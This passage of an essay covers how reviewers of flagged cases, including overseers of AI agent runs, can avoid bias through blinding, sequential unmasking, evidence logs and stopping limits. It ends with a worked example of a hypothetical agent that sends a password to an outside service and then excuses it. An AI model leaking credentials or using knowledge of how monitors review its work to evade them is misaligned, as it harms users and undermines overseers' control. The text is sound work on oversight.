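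An AI second reader that sees the first verdict is not an independent check. Suppose an AI judge working alone fails 90 per cent of bad runs and 10 per cent of good ones, so that its verdict of "failed" has a likelihood ratio of 9. If it first sees a note that says "failed", and the note reverses 40 per cent of its correct verdicts on good runs, it will fail 46 per cent of them. Even if it also fails every bad run, the ratio drops to about 2. A supervisor who still treats the second verdict as independent will greatly overestimate how much it adds to the first.

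Hiding the first verdict from a second reader wouldn't make that reader neutral. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed identical numbers that were described as being about different things. In all three subject areas, they answered "yes" most often when the description fitted what the model already believed, and least often when it went against that belief. Two copies of one model are likely to share such beliefs, so they may make the same mistake even if neither sees the other's verdict.

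### Whether the results apply to people

Brown and colleagues tested only AI judges, so applying their results to people is an inference. Language models may be easier to sway than people. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a game of choosing between baskets of prizes, in which people accepted a preselected basket about 88 per cent of the time and models accepted it even more often. A person who has counted 200 rows herself may also be less willing than a model to defer to an expert she has never met.

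On the other hand, wrong suggestions have misled physicians and people who report illegal posts, even when the case contained the information they needed to correct the suggestion. Wrong suggestions would probably mislead reviewers of agent trajectories too. But these reviewers might err differently from the Claude judges, for instance by giving up on a long record before reaching the decisive step.

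No published experiment appears to have asked people to read long agent trajectories with a true or false flag and record their belief at each stage. Dissanayake and colleagues used short tasks without a flag, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for a single verdict on each finished run. Anthropic's testers judged one command at a time.

The missing experiment would give reviewers the same trajectories, some sound and some faulty, with a flag, a reassuring note or neither. About every 20 steps, the reviewers would estimate the probability that the agent had done something wrong and say how they interpreted the latest steps. Comparing the two answers would help show whether they were reinterpreting the steps or giving them too little weight. Each trajectory should end with decisive evidence, to show which reviewers could still change their minds. Another group should give only a final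 verdict, because stating a belief every 20 steps might itself harden it.

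## Protection by controlling what reviewers see and when

Until a reviewer sees a flag, it can't affect how she reads the evidence. Institutions can therefore show her the evidence first, or give the case to someone who doesn't know about the flag. Forensic laboratories have thought about such measures the longest, because their examiners often know whom the police suspect.

### Sequential unmasking

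In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Investigators later found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. An examiner who has studied a suspect's clear print may see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene, and then count those features as evidence of a match. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory now puts more emphasis on working in one direction, from the evidence to the suspect, at least partly because of that inquiry.

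Forensic scientists had proposed such a procedure for DNA in 2008, under the name *Sequential Unmasking*. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, made it stricter and called the result linear sequential unmasking. If the examiner doesn't need a fact, such as a suspect's confession, a case manager can simply withhold it. But she does need the suspect's print, so the procedure only delays it:

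1. She examines the trace from the crime scene alone and records what she finds.
2. She records how confident she is in each judgement.
3. She then sees the suspect's sample and compares the two.
4. She may revise her first analysis, but only within limits, and she documents every change.

The 2008 version allowed unlimited changes as long as the examiner documented them, which makes bias visible but doesn't prevent it. Dror and colleagues suggest capping the number of changes, or letting the examiner add features but not delete any. The rules could also depend on her initial confidence. She could revise a doubtful judgement fairly easily, but if she had called it certain, the laboratory could send the change to a second examiner for blind review or forbid it.

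An expanded version from 2021 covers other kinds of expert decision. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the validity of testimony* that the expert should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. The bank's reviewer would read the café's transactions before the alert and her colleague's note. Someone reviewing an agent's trajectory could read the commands and their results first, then the agent's explanations, and the monitor's verdict last.

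This procedure mainly protects against reinterpretation. If the reviewer writes "name illegible" beside the smudged invoice before she hears of a shell company, she can't later relabel it as that company's invoice without leaving a record of the change. The procedure does less to prevent underweighting, because she can still give the flag too much weight once she sees it.

### Whether sequential unmasking works

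The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence that this procedure cures it. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In their own experiment, 149 laypeople compared a culprit's face with three candidates, none of whom was the culprit. Participants rated a candidate's likeness to the culprit at 4.2 out of 7 when he had been randomly assigned a computer score of 98, and at 3.2 when he had been assigned 84. The scores didn't affect whom they identified. But when the researchers instead described one randomly chosen candidate as having a criminal record, he received 51 per cent of the identifications, against about a quarter for each of the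 others.

A direct test of delaying information had a disappointing result. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, nearly all with no experience of assessing offenders, to assess a fictional man convicted of rape. Participants used his age and criminal history to fill in part of a standard risk scale, and learned that his risk of reoffending was below average. They then said whether they would rate his risk higher or lower than the scale did. Some also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim.

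| When participants saw the extra details | Departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before filling in the scale | 76% |
| After filling in the scale | 72% |

Almost all the departures were upwards, and about three-quarters of those who raised the risk after seeing the extra details used them to justify it. Withholding the details helped, but delaying them hardly did, probably because the scale left little room for interpretation and everyone learned its correct result before giving a final assessment. Participants were unlikely to misread the scale, so delay had few misreadings to prevent. They made their errors when they weighed the extra details against the scale, and by then they had all the details.

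Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who support the method, objected that the method requires leaving out irrelevant information altogether. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, replied that forensic psychologists have little guidance on what is relevant, and that German law requires them to assess each case individually. They agree that experts still need to test the full procedure, including the documented changes. Their experiment is good evidence against relying on delay alone, but it provides little evidence about smudged prints or ambiguous agent logs, where delay can do more to protect a reviewer's judgment.

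Somebody also has to choose the order in which reviewers see the evidence. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's testimony about abuse. Thirty-seven per cent would read the transcript, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement, while 31 per cent would start with the recording and then read the transcript. Some thought the recording was the most accurate evidence, and others feared that the child's emotions would sway them. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers laboratories a worksheet and training examples, but laboratories can't use a worksheet to settle a disagreement about which evidence is more biasing. A bank would have to work out the order for each type of case, then either pay someone other than the reviewer to enforce it or program its software to do so.

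### Judgement before advice

A simpler measure is to show the reviewer everything in the case except the AI's answer, and reveal that answer only after she gives her own view. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessments together with the image, while the other eight recorded a diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's assessments. The last two rows of the table cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

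| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy overall | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first made the radiologists less deferential but not more accurate, because they resisted more of the AI's good advice as well as more of its mistakes. The AI alone was 94 per cent accurate. Taken at face value, the last two rows mean that judging first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance, but the trade-off is real, and a reviewer who resists the AI indiscriminately loses more when the AI is more accurate.

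In Everett and colleagues' trial with physicians, answering first likewise brought no gain, and the AI was also strong, scoring 87 per cent alone. Fogliato and colleagues also describe three earlier experiments with laypeople. One found that people predicted slightly better when they answered first, another found no difference, and the third found that they relied less on wrong advice. The pathology review *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* recommends an independent first reading before AI hints appear. The experiments support this as a way to reduce deference, but not as a reliable way to improve accuracy.

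Both groups of radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first didn't add the expected time. But radiologists who judged first tended to stick to their answers. After seeing the AI's assessments, they changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5 per cent of those where they disagreed with it. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed, and they rated the AI as less useful.

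Confidence seems to make people stick to their answers more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 answers that 27 people gave before seeing an AI's prediction, all of which differed from that prediction. Each additional point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, went with about 42 per cent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. Confident people often have good reasons, so this isn't necessarily bias. But a reviewer who has committed to "harmless" may give too little weight to a correct alert.

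A reviewer who judges first therefore forms her initial reading without the AI's influence, but she risks locking herself in to her own verdict. Park and colleagues' experiment with discs suggests that this risk is serious, because people's own answers biased them more than a cue did. An institution could ask the reviewer to record what she observed and what remains unclear before she chooses between "suspicious" and "harmless". This should keep most of the benefit while committing her less, but it needs testing.

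### Reading the source before the summary

Many reviewers receive a summary rather than a verdict, and when they read it matters too. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products three times, after reading a description, an AI summary of customer reviews, and four actual reviews. Half saw the reviews before the summary. The researchers edited the summaries so that the same product could have a positive or a negative one.

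In the study's statistical model, a negative summary lowered people's opinion by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.6 when they read it afterwards. Part of this difference is reasonable, since someone who has read the reviews has less to learn from a summary of them. But participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summary, and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

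The reviews had about the same influence in either position. This suggests that a bad summary doesn't stop people from learning from the source if they go on to read it. But choosing garbage bags for a friend is very different from deciding whether an agent sabotaged a database, so the result may not carry over. An overseer could still read a sample of the agent's commands before opening the summary of its run, though reading all of them first would use up the time the summary was meant to save.

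### Blinded second readers and fresh reviewers

A second reader can correct the first only if she doesn't make the same mistake. Knowing the first verdict makes her more likely to repeat it, even if she is told to ignore it, so withholding the verdict is safer than warning her about it. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a facial-recognition system's supposed answers swayed people who had been asked to disregard them. Oberlader and Verschuere cite a meta-analysis covering 8,474 people, which found that inadmissible evidence influenced jurors despite instructions to ignore it.

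Breast screening has long used two readers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested how second readers respond to seeing the first reader's marks. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer, after either an AI or another radiologist had read them. The odds that they overturned a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a radiologist. They may have trusted colleagues more, or the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, even though the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was right.

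If trust is the reason, an institution needs to hide a colleague's verdict at least as carefully as a machine's. But all the second readers in this study could see the first reader's marks, so it can't show how much blinding would have helped. Stewart and Kukucka recommend that a qualified colleague verify facial-recognition matches blind, repeating the comparison without knowing the first result. Their experiment supports the reason for blind verification but didn't test the procedure.

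Even when the first reviewer's verdict is hidden, the second reviewer needs her own access to the original record, because the same faulty summary can mislead them both. Suppose that for 15 per cent of harmless agent runs, the summary omits the user's permission to switch off the logging tool, and everyone who reads such a summary condemns the run. Each reviewer also wrongly condemns 5 per cent of the harmless runs with complete summaries, independently of the other. Overall, each reviewer wrongly condemns about 19 per cent of harmless runs. A supervisor who thought their errors were independent would expect both to condemn the same run in about 4 per cent of harmless cases, but they do so in about 15 per cent.

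Sending disagreements to a third person has the same limitation, because a mistake that everyone agrees on is never sent. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, notes that such arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them.

In a case that lasts weeks, the second reader can be a new reviewer who takes over partway through. The first reviewer should pass on what she saw, such as "no deposits for four days", but not her explanation that the owner was avoiding attention. The military lawyer in Uruzgan also joined late, but he applied a different standard, so his example doesn't show how much being new helped. Changing reviewers also loses some knowledge of the case, and the new reviewer needs time to catch up.

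A blinded reader can expose reinterpretation and underweighting, since she doesn't start from the belief that caused them. She can't correct mistakes caused by something neither reader knows. Reviewing everything twice roughly doubles the work. A bank could save time by asking for a second reading only when the first reviewer wants to freeze an account, but then the second reader would know the first one's decision whenever she received a file.

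### Mixing flagged cases with unflagged ones

Hiding the flag achieves little if every case in the queue has one. A reviewer who works only on alerts knows that the program suspected this café, even if she can't see its score. If ordinary cases are mixed in, a file's presence in the queue is a weaker sign of wrongdoing, so she has less reason to read a cash deposit as suspicious.

Forensic scientists have proposed a similar measure called an evidence line-up. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the examiner has to find the sample that matches the trace among several, some of which are foils. When facial-recognition software returns a list of candidates, Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who can't have committed the crime, for instance because they had already died. Without such faces, everyone on the list is a suspect, so no choice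 is obviously wrong. If an examiner picks at random from five known-innocent faces and one innocent suspect, the laboratory can detect her mistake five times out of six.

They also repeat a suggestion from fingerprint work to remove the computer's scores and shuffle its list of candidates. They describe an earlier experiment in which researchers shuffled such lists without telling the examiners. The examiners spent longest on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Shuffling takes almost no extra work, and it spreads this error over different candidates instead of concentrating it on the computer's top-ranked one.

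Adding whole cases takes more work. In the earlier example, the bank's program flagged 585 of 10,000 accounts, about 15 per cent of which were laundering money. If the bank added one randomly chosen unflagged account for each flagged one, reviewers would have 1,170 files to read, and the share of launderers would fall to about 8 per cent. Adding one for every four flagged accounts would increase the work by only a quarter, but reviewers could still assume an 80 per cent chance that any given file had been flagged. Reviewers who seldom see a real case may also become less alert to one.

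The added files are useful if they reveal launderers that the program missed. But they also expose customers whom nobody suspects to a search of their finances, and a search of innocent people can turn up things that look bad, as Google's search of the father's photographs did. Using closed cases with known outcomes instead would avoid most of that intrusion and let the bank measure its reviewers' error rates.

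Mixing adds the least work at the second reading. Suppose the first reviewers want to freeze 100 of the 585 accounts. The bank could mix those 100 with 100 accounts that the first reviewers had cleared and send them all to blinded second readers. That adds 200 readings, compared with 585 if every flagged account were reviewed again. It also checks for lock-in towards "harmless", which the bank would miss if it rechecked only the accounts marked for freezing.

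### The objection that hiding a flag wastes information

Examiners raise the serious objection that context can make their decisions more accurate. The bank's flag has a likelihood ratio of 18, so a reviewer who never learns of it misses strong evidence. In Curley and colleagues' experiment, 195 people watched short videos of someone walking down a corridor and then judged whether a face matched. When the face did match, people who had read that another person had declared a match were more accurate, more confident and faster.

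*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by William Thompson, who modelled how forensic decisions affect verdicts. If irrelevant information, such as photographs of mutilated victims, leads an examiner to declare a match on weaker evidence, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. This answers the objection for information that has no bearing on guilt, but not for a flag that is right far more often than chance.

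Even when a flag is useful, it matters who uses it and how often. Stewart and Kukucka point out that an examiner who relies on context may reach the right answer for the wrong reasons, and that others may then count the same evidence twice. If a confession persuades a fingerprint examiner that two prints match, the court hears about a confession and a match, although the match adds no evidence beyond the confession.

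The institution can therefore withhold the flag until the reviewer has recorded a reading of the evidence, then combine the flag and the reading once. Suppose the starting chance of laundering is 1 per cent. The café's records, properly read, are half as likely if the owner is laundering money as if the owner is honest, but a reviewer who knows about the flag judges them three times as likely if the owner is laundering money.

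| Use of the flag | Ratio for the flag | Ratio for the records | Chance of laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never used | None | 1/2 | 0.5% |
| Shown first, and affects the reading | 18 | 3 | 35% |
| Shown afterwards and combined once | 18 | 1/2 | 8% |

The last method keeps the information in the flag without letting it affect how the reviewer reads the other evidence. It also addresses the problem in Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment, where participants decided for themselves how much the late information should count. A bank that knows how often its program flags launderers and honest customers can give the reviewer the ratio of 18, so she doesn't have to guess it. Giving her the ratio protects against underweighting, since delay alone leaves her free to discount whichever evidence she likes less.

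Blinding doesn't prevent all double-counting, however. If the program flagged the café for its evening deposits and the reviewer also counts those deposits against the owner, the bank will count them twice even though she never saw the flag. To allow for this, the bank could look at past cases in which a flag and a blinded review both suggested laundering, and see what share of those customers were laundering money. If the bank has enough cases with known outcomes, that share gives it a single figure for the two signals together.

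Sometimes a reviewer needs part of the flag to do her job. Someone who reads 300 steps of an agent's work without guidance may never notice that it disabled a logging tool at step 140. The monitor could give her a list containing that step and several chosen at random, without its verdict, so that a step wouldn't look incriminating just because it was listed. She would describe what the agent did at each step before learning which one had caused the alert and why.

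## Protection by controlling how evidence is recorded and when review ends

Hiding a flag doesn't protect a reviewer from the opinion she forms as she reads. An institution can also decide what she writes down, which questions she answers about each item, and when she has to stop.

### Criteria written before the review

Before opening the café's records, the bank's reviewer could list which findings would clear the owner, which would count against him, and which would be neutral. If she has listed days without deposits as neutral, she will find it harder to call four of them a sign that he was being cautious. The list mainly protects against reinterpretation, because she decides what an observation means before she sees it.

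The closest test of advance criteria is Ebersole's doctoral dissertation, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019). In one experiment, some participants committed to an evaluation of new scientific studies before they knew the results. Their initial beliefs then had no relation to how they evaluated the evidence, and they changed their minds more than the others did. In other experiments, people predicted how well they would do on a hard anagram task. Those who reported their predictions only after the task reported numbers closer to their actual scores. A reviewer who tries to recall her expectations afterwards may likewise remember expecting whatever she found, so she should write them down beforehand. But these participants weren't judging a long series of ambiguous observations, and nobody appears to have tested advance criteria with reviewers of flagged cases.

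The criteria for clearing someone also have to be ones that an innocent person would probably meet. The air controller in Uruzgan could say that a turn to the north would have cleared the convoy, but few innocent drivers would have made that turn. Suppose 5 per cent of innocent convoys turn north and 0.5 per cent of hostile ones do. The likelihood ratio of hostile to innocent is then 1/10 for turning north but about 1.05 for carrying on, which is almost neutral.

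Supplier invoices would be a better criterion for the café. If 80 per cent of honest owners and 20 per cent of launderers can produce invoices that match their takings, matching invoices have a ratio of 1/4. The reviewer must then accept that missing invoices have a ratio of 4. If a finding counts in the owner's favour, its absence must count at least a little against him.

### An evidence log

In an evidence log, the reviewer gives each item its own line and estimates how probable it would be if the suspicion were true and if it were false. The second estimate makes her consider the innocent case, which people tend to leave out. The two estimates also record how strong the evidence is, unlike the "fits" or "does not fit" entries in an ACH table. ACH's record is a reason for caution, since Dhami and colleagues observed that it may make judgements less consistent.

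Trials of a simpler exercise have had conflicting results. In *Reducing tunnel vision with a pen‐and‐paper tool* (Rassin, 2018), participants read about a criminal case, and some scored how well each piece of evidence fitted both the main scenario and an alternative. The scoring appeared to reduce tunnel vision. But Niccolson and Rassin (2024), in *The effect of confession evidence on conviction, and considering alternative scenarios*, found no such benefit among 230 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a case with strong evidence against a suspect, which for some of them included a confession. Among those who read about the confession, officers who weighed each piece of evidence against an alternative suspect were no less convinced of guilt than officers who didn't.

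The later trial was a weak test, because the confession hadn't made officers more convinced in the first place. A careful officer could also consider the alternative, find that the evidence against the main suspect was strong, and rightly remain convinced. Becoming less convinced is an improvement only if the suspect is innocent. A better trial would include guilty and innocent suspects and measure whether the log helped people tell them apart.

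Software could supply the evidence for each side. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which people saw evidence for and against each possible answer instead of an AI's recommendation. They became more accurate and accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI, but rejected slightly more right ones. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), a later test of the same idea, found no significant improvement, and participants engaged little with the evidence. Reviewers who write the entries themselves may think about them more, but they may also copy them out mechanically.

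The log should also show where each item came from. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), people had to combine reports that partly repeated the same information. The typical participant scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 (allowing fully for the repetition) to 1 (ignoring it). Higher pay hardly changed the typical score, which was 0.65, but it fell to 0 in a simpler version of the task. Drawing attention to the independent signals behind the reports also had a large effect. This is good evidence for grouping items by source. In the café's file, the program's alert and the colleague's note that repeats it would share one line and one ratio.

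The reviewer should leave the verdict blank until she has finished the log. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes experiments by Carlson and Russo in which mock jurors' tentative leanings biased how they viewed new evidence. Seeing a running total could bias the reviewer in the same way, so a program should multiply the ratios without showing her the result.

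### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases arise because people don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this in two experiments, one about new evidence on social issues and one about impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. A likely reason is that most people think they are already being fair, whereas a specific question gives them something to do.

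The bank's reviewer could ask herself how she would have reacted if the café owner had filed no tax return. If she would have counted a missing return against him, she can't also count the filed one against him. She can catch this contradiction without knowing how many launderers file returns.

Later studies support the method, but mostly on narrower measures. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts were less influenced by an anchor after listing arguments against it. Fahsing, Rachlew and May (2023), in *Have you considered the opposite?*, reported promising results with 100 police officers. But the experiment measured the alternative hypotheses that officers formulated, so it doesn't show whether they would reach more correct verdicts.

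Telling people about the method once may not be enough. In *‘Consider the Opposite’* (van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues, 2020), students who practised it and received feedback did better on confirmation-bias problems than students who received none, but no better on problems involving other biases. A bank should therefore train café-account reviewers on café accounts, rather than expect a general lesson about bias to carry over.

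### Critical-thinking training

Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, gave US Army officers 90 minutes of training built around an imaginary crystal ball. An officer picks an assessment he is sure of, and the crystal ball tells him it is wrong. He has to explain how it could be wrong. The crystal ball then rejects his explanation, and he has to think of another. One class found nine ways in which an officer's "certain" prediction about a river crossing could fail, including that the enemy had no crossing equipment.

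In another crystal ball exercise, officers must assume that an assessment is right and explain an observation that conflicts with it. If the enemy bombs a bridge on its own expected route, they might suggest that the bombing was a mistake or a deception, or that the enemy has better bridging equipment than they had thought. By itself, this would give officers practice in explaining evidence away, so Cohen and colleagues also had them judge how plausible the explanations were and change the assessment if it needed too many implausible ones.

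The team compared 29 trained officers at one base with eight untrained officers at another. The trained officers were significantly more accurate on two of eight problems, measured against a retired general's ratings. If the training had no effect and the tests were independent, two or more such results would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Differences between the bases could also have contributed.

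Training had only one significant effect on confirmation bias, a reduction. On two other problems, trained officers seemed more willing to explain away conflicting evidence, and the general's ratings suggested they were right to do so. Their confidence didn't fall overall, so they hadn't simply learned to doubt everything. But Cohen and colleagues tested them straight after the course and didn't measure how long the benefit lasted.

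A much larger trial randomly selected which of 2,070 Chicago police officers would be trained to find other interpretations of what they saw. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, trained officers considered more evidence in an assessment four months later and better remembered information that contradicted their first assumptions. On duty, they were 23 per cent less likely to use non-lethal force and 23 per cent less likely to make discretionary arrests. They recovered as many firearms and stopped as many drivers as untrained officers, which is some evidence that they weren't just ignoring crime. The effects appeared to weaken later in the year.

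In *Arresting Flexibility*, Simonsohn (2025) doubts the field results. The p-values for arrests and force, which measure how easily chance could produce such differences, were borderline at 0.048 and 0.051. The researchers had also listed at least 43 outcomes without fixing the period they would analyse. Over a full year, the p-value for the same measure of force was 0.152. The researchers replied that they had chosen four months because they assessed the officers in person at that point. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that training makes people think of alternatives than that it improves their decisions at work.

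### Devil's advocates and red teams

After the Kabul strike, the Air Force inspector general recommended a red team to argue against the prevailing interpretation. Such a team could supply innocent explanations that a strike cell hasn't considered, but its effect may depend on whether its members believe what they argue.

Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants who favoured low compensation in a legal case read the same argument for high compensation. Some believed that the dissenter held this view, while others knew that the experimenter had assigned it. The assigned dissent mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that people can't really debate someone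 who is pretending. She adds that a sincere challenge can free others to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong.

Assigned dissent has some use. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro), 25 groups worked on a complex plan. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectic inquiry, another formal way of introducing disagreement, though they took longer. But neither experiment shows that dissent would stop someone from acting on a false suspicion, since better thoughts and assumptions don't always change a decision.

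In the Uruzgan convoy case, sincere dissenters' objections never reached the ground commander. A dissenter therefore needs a way to reach the person who decides, and perhaps the power to delay an irreversible action until someone has answered the objection in writing. An institution can find sincere dissent by having two people review the same case separately and then discuss any disagreement.

If a red team always argues for innocence, the fact that it does so is not evidence of innocence. Reviewers should change their minds only because of what the team finds. Otherwise, they may learn to discount the team even when it is right.

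### When to stop

A reviewer who has to "keep watching until she is sure" can usually finish only by finding something incriminating, because another ordinary day can't make her sure that the café owner is innocent. He stays under suspicion until she freezes his account or gives up.

If she reads every item correctly, at most one harmless case in 90 will ever reach a threshold of 90 for the combined likelihood ratio, however long she watches. But if she misreads neutral items as slightly incriminating, every harmless case will eventually reach the threshold, as the café's deposits did after twelve evenings. A limit of eight items would have stopped her well short of it, though it would not have corrected her reading.

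Someone should set the limit before the review begins. In Chicago, the choice of period changed how strong the results looked, and a reviewer who chooses when to stop could likewise stop just after a suspicious week. Cohen and colleagues describe a "Quick Test", under which officers continue to question an assessment only while they have time, an error would be serious and the situation is unfamiliar. The training did not include this test. The Kabul strike also shows a danger in leaving this judgement to the people watching. The team thought it had little time partly because it believed the car held a bomb.

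When the review reaches its limit, the reviewer should close the case, pass it on or act. How sure she needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If wrongly freezing an account for a day does a quarter as much harm as letting a launderer continue for that day, the bank should freeze it when the chance of laundering exceeds 20 per cent. If wrongly closing an account for good does 19 times as much harm as leaving a launderer's account open, the bank should close it only when that chance exceeds 95 per cent. A temporary, reversible measure can therefore be reasonable on evidence too weak for a final verdict.

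The argument for these limits is mathematical, and nobody appears to have tested them with people who review flagged cases. A limit that is too short would let real offenders go, particularly if the bank closes every undecided case.

### Seeded cases and feedback

An institution can measure its reviewers' mistakes by adding cases with known answers to their queue. Anthropic's outside firm did something similar when it put one dangerous command into each tester's session. To detect lock-in, the institution should include some cases that start out suspicious but end with decisive evidence of innocence, and others that start out reassuring but end with decisive evidence of a fault. A reviewer who can't change her mind will fail these even if she does well on ordinary cases.

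The reviewer also needs to learn how well she did. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed more hidden defects after they found out how well their earlier solutions had worked, and feedback helped the students in van Brussel and colleagues' study. Neither study placed test cases in a professional reviewer's normal workload, so the argument for doing that is still partly an inference.

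The bank should score reviewers separately on harmless and harmful seeded cases. If every seeded case is harmless, a reviewer can get a perfect score by clearing everything. Each score also needs many cases to be reliable. If a reviewer wrongly condemns four of 20 harmless cases, her true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. For real cases, the bank should follow up some of the accounts that reviewers cleared as well as those they froze.

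### A worked review of a 200-step agent run

Suppose an agent moves a customer database to a new server in 200 steps, and a monitor flags the run for mishandling credentials, such as passwords. All figures here are illustrative. Two per cent of such runs mishandle credentials, and the monitor flags 60 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, so the flag has a likelihood ratio of 12.

The reviewer combines several of the measures above with a delayed flag. Some of these measures have more support than others, and nobody has tested the combination.

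| What the reviewer does | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Writes down criteria before opening the run | Ebersole's experiments, on other tasks |
| Records her reading before she learns of the flag | Mixed trials |
| Estimates each item's probability both ways | Mixed trials, including Rassin's |
| Marks items that share a source | Enke and Zimmermann's experiment |
| Gives no verdict until the log is complete | Experiments with mock jurors |
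| Stops at a fixed limit | Reasoning alone |
| Passes undecided cases to a fresh reviewer | Reasoning alone |

Her form asks about credentials in every run, flagged or not. She first defines mishandling as sending a credential anywhere outside the task's access list, by accident or on purpose. A network record showing that the password went only to the approved server would count strongly in the agent's favour. Failed logins and the agent's assurances would be neutral.

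She will examine every step in which the agent handled a credential, then the network record, and stop. If the chance of a fault is at least 90 per cent, she will report one. If it is below 2 per cent, she will close the case. Otherwise, she will pass it on.

The log covers two versions of the run, one harmless and one harmful. They are identical until the last entry.

| Entry | Probability if mishandled | Probability if handled properly | Ratio |
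|---|---|---|---|
| Step 12: agent reads a settings file containing the password | 98% | 98% | 1 |
| Step 47: agent fails to log in twice, then succeeds | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Step 88: agent writes that it will keep the password secure | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Step 121: agent copies the password into a temporary file | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Step 176: agent deletes the temporary file | 40% | 80% | 1/2 |
| Network record, harmless run: password went only to the approved server | 10% | 90% | 1/9 |
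| Network record, harmful run: password also went to an outside error-reporting service | 20% | 0.2% | 100 |

The 0.2 per cent allows for a faulty network record or an out-of-date access list. When the log is complete, the reviewer learns that step 121 triggered the alert. She crosses out her ratio of 3, because the monitor's 12 already includes that step. The starting odds are 2 to 98, so the calculations are:

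Harmless run: 2/98 × 12 × 1/2 × 1/9 = 0.014, or a 1.3 per cent chance of a fault

Harmful run: 2/98 × 12 × 1/2 × 100 = 12.2, or a 92 per cent chance of a fault

She closes the harmless run and reports the harmful one. A reviewer locked in to "guilty" might have given each of the three neutral entries a ratio of 1.5, counted step 121 twice, and treated the deletion as concealment, with a ratio of 2. That reviewer would have been 83 per cent sure of a fault before reaching the network record. Even after reading that record correctly, she would still have put the chance of a fault in the harmless run at 36 per cent, too high to close it.

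Protection against false alarms must not lead reviewers to excuse real faults. In the harmful run, the agent might explain that it sent the password to the outside service because the service was a routine debugging tool, but the reviewer decided in advance that the reason doesn't matter. If she accepted the excuse anyway and gave the network record a ratio of only 2, she would arrive at 20 per cent, and under her own rule she would still have to pass the case on rather than close it.

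The next reviewer should receive the original record and the criteria, but not the first reviewer's ratios or total. Meanwhile, the company can replace the password, which takes little effort and stops anyone from using the old one if it has leaked.
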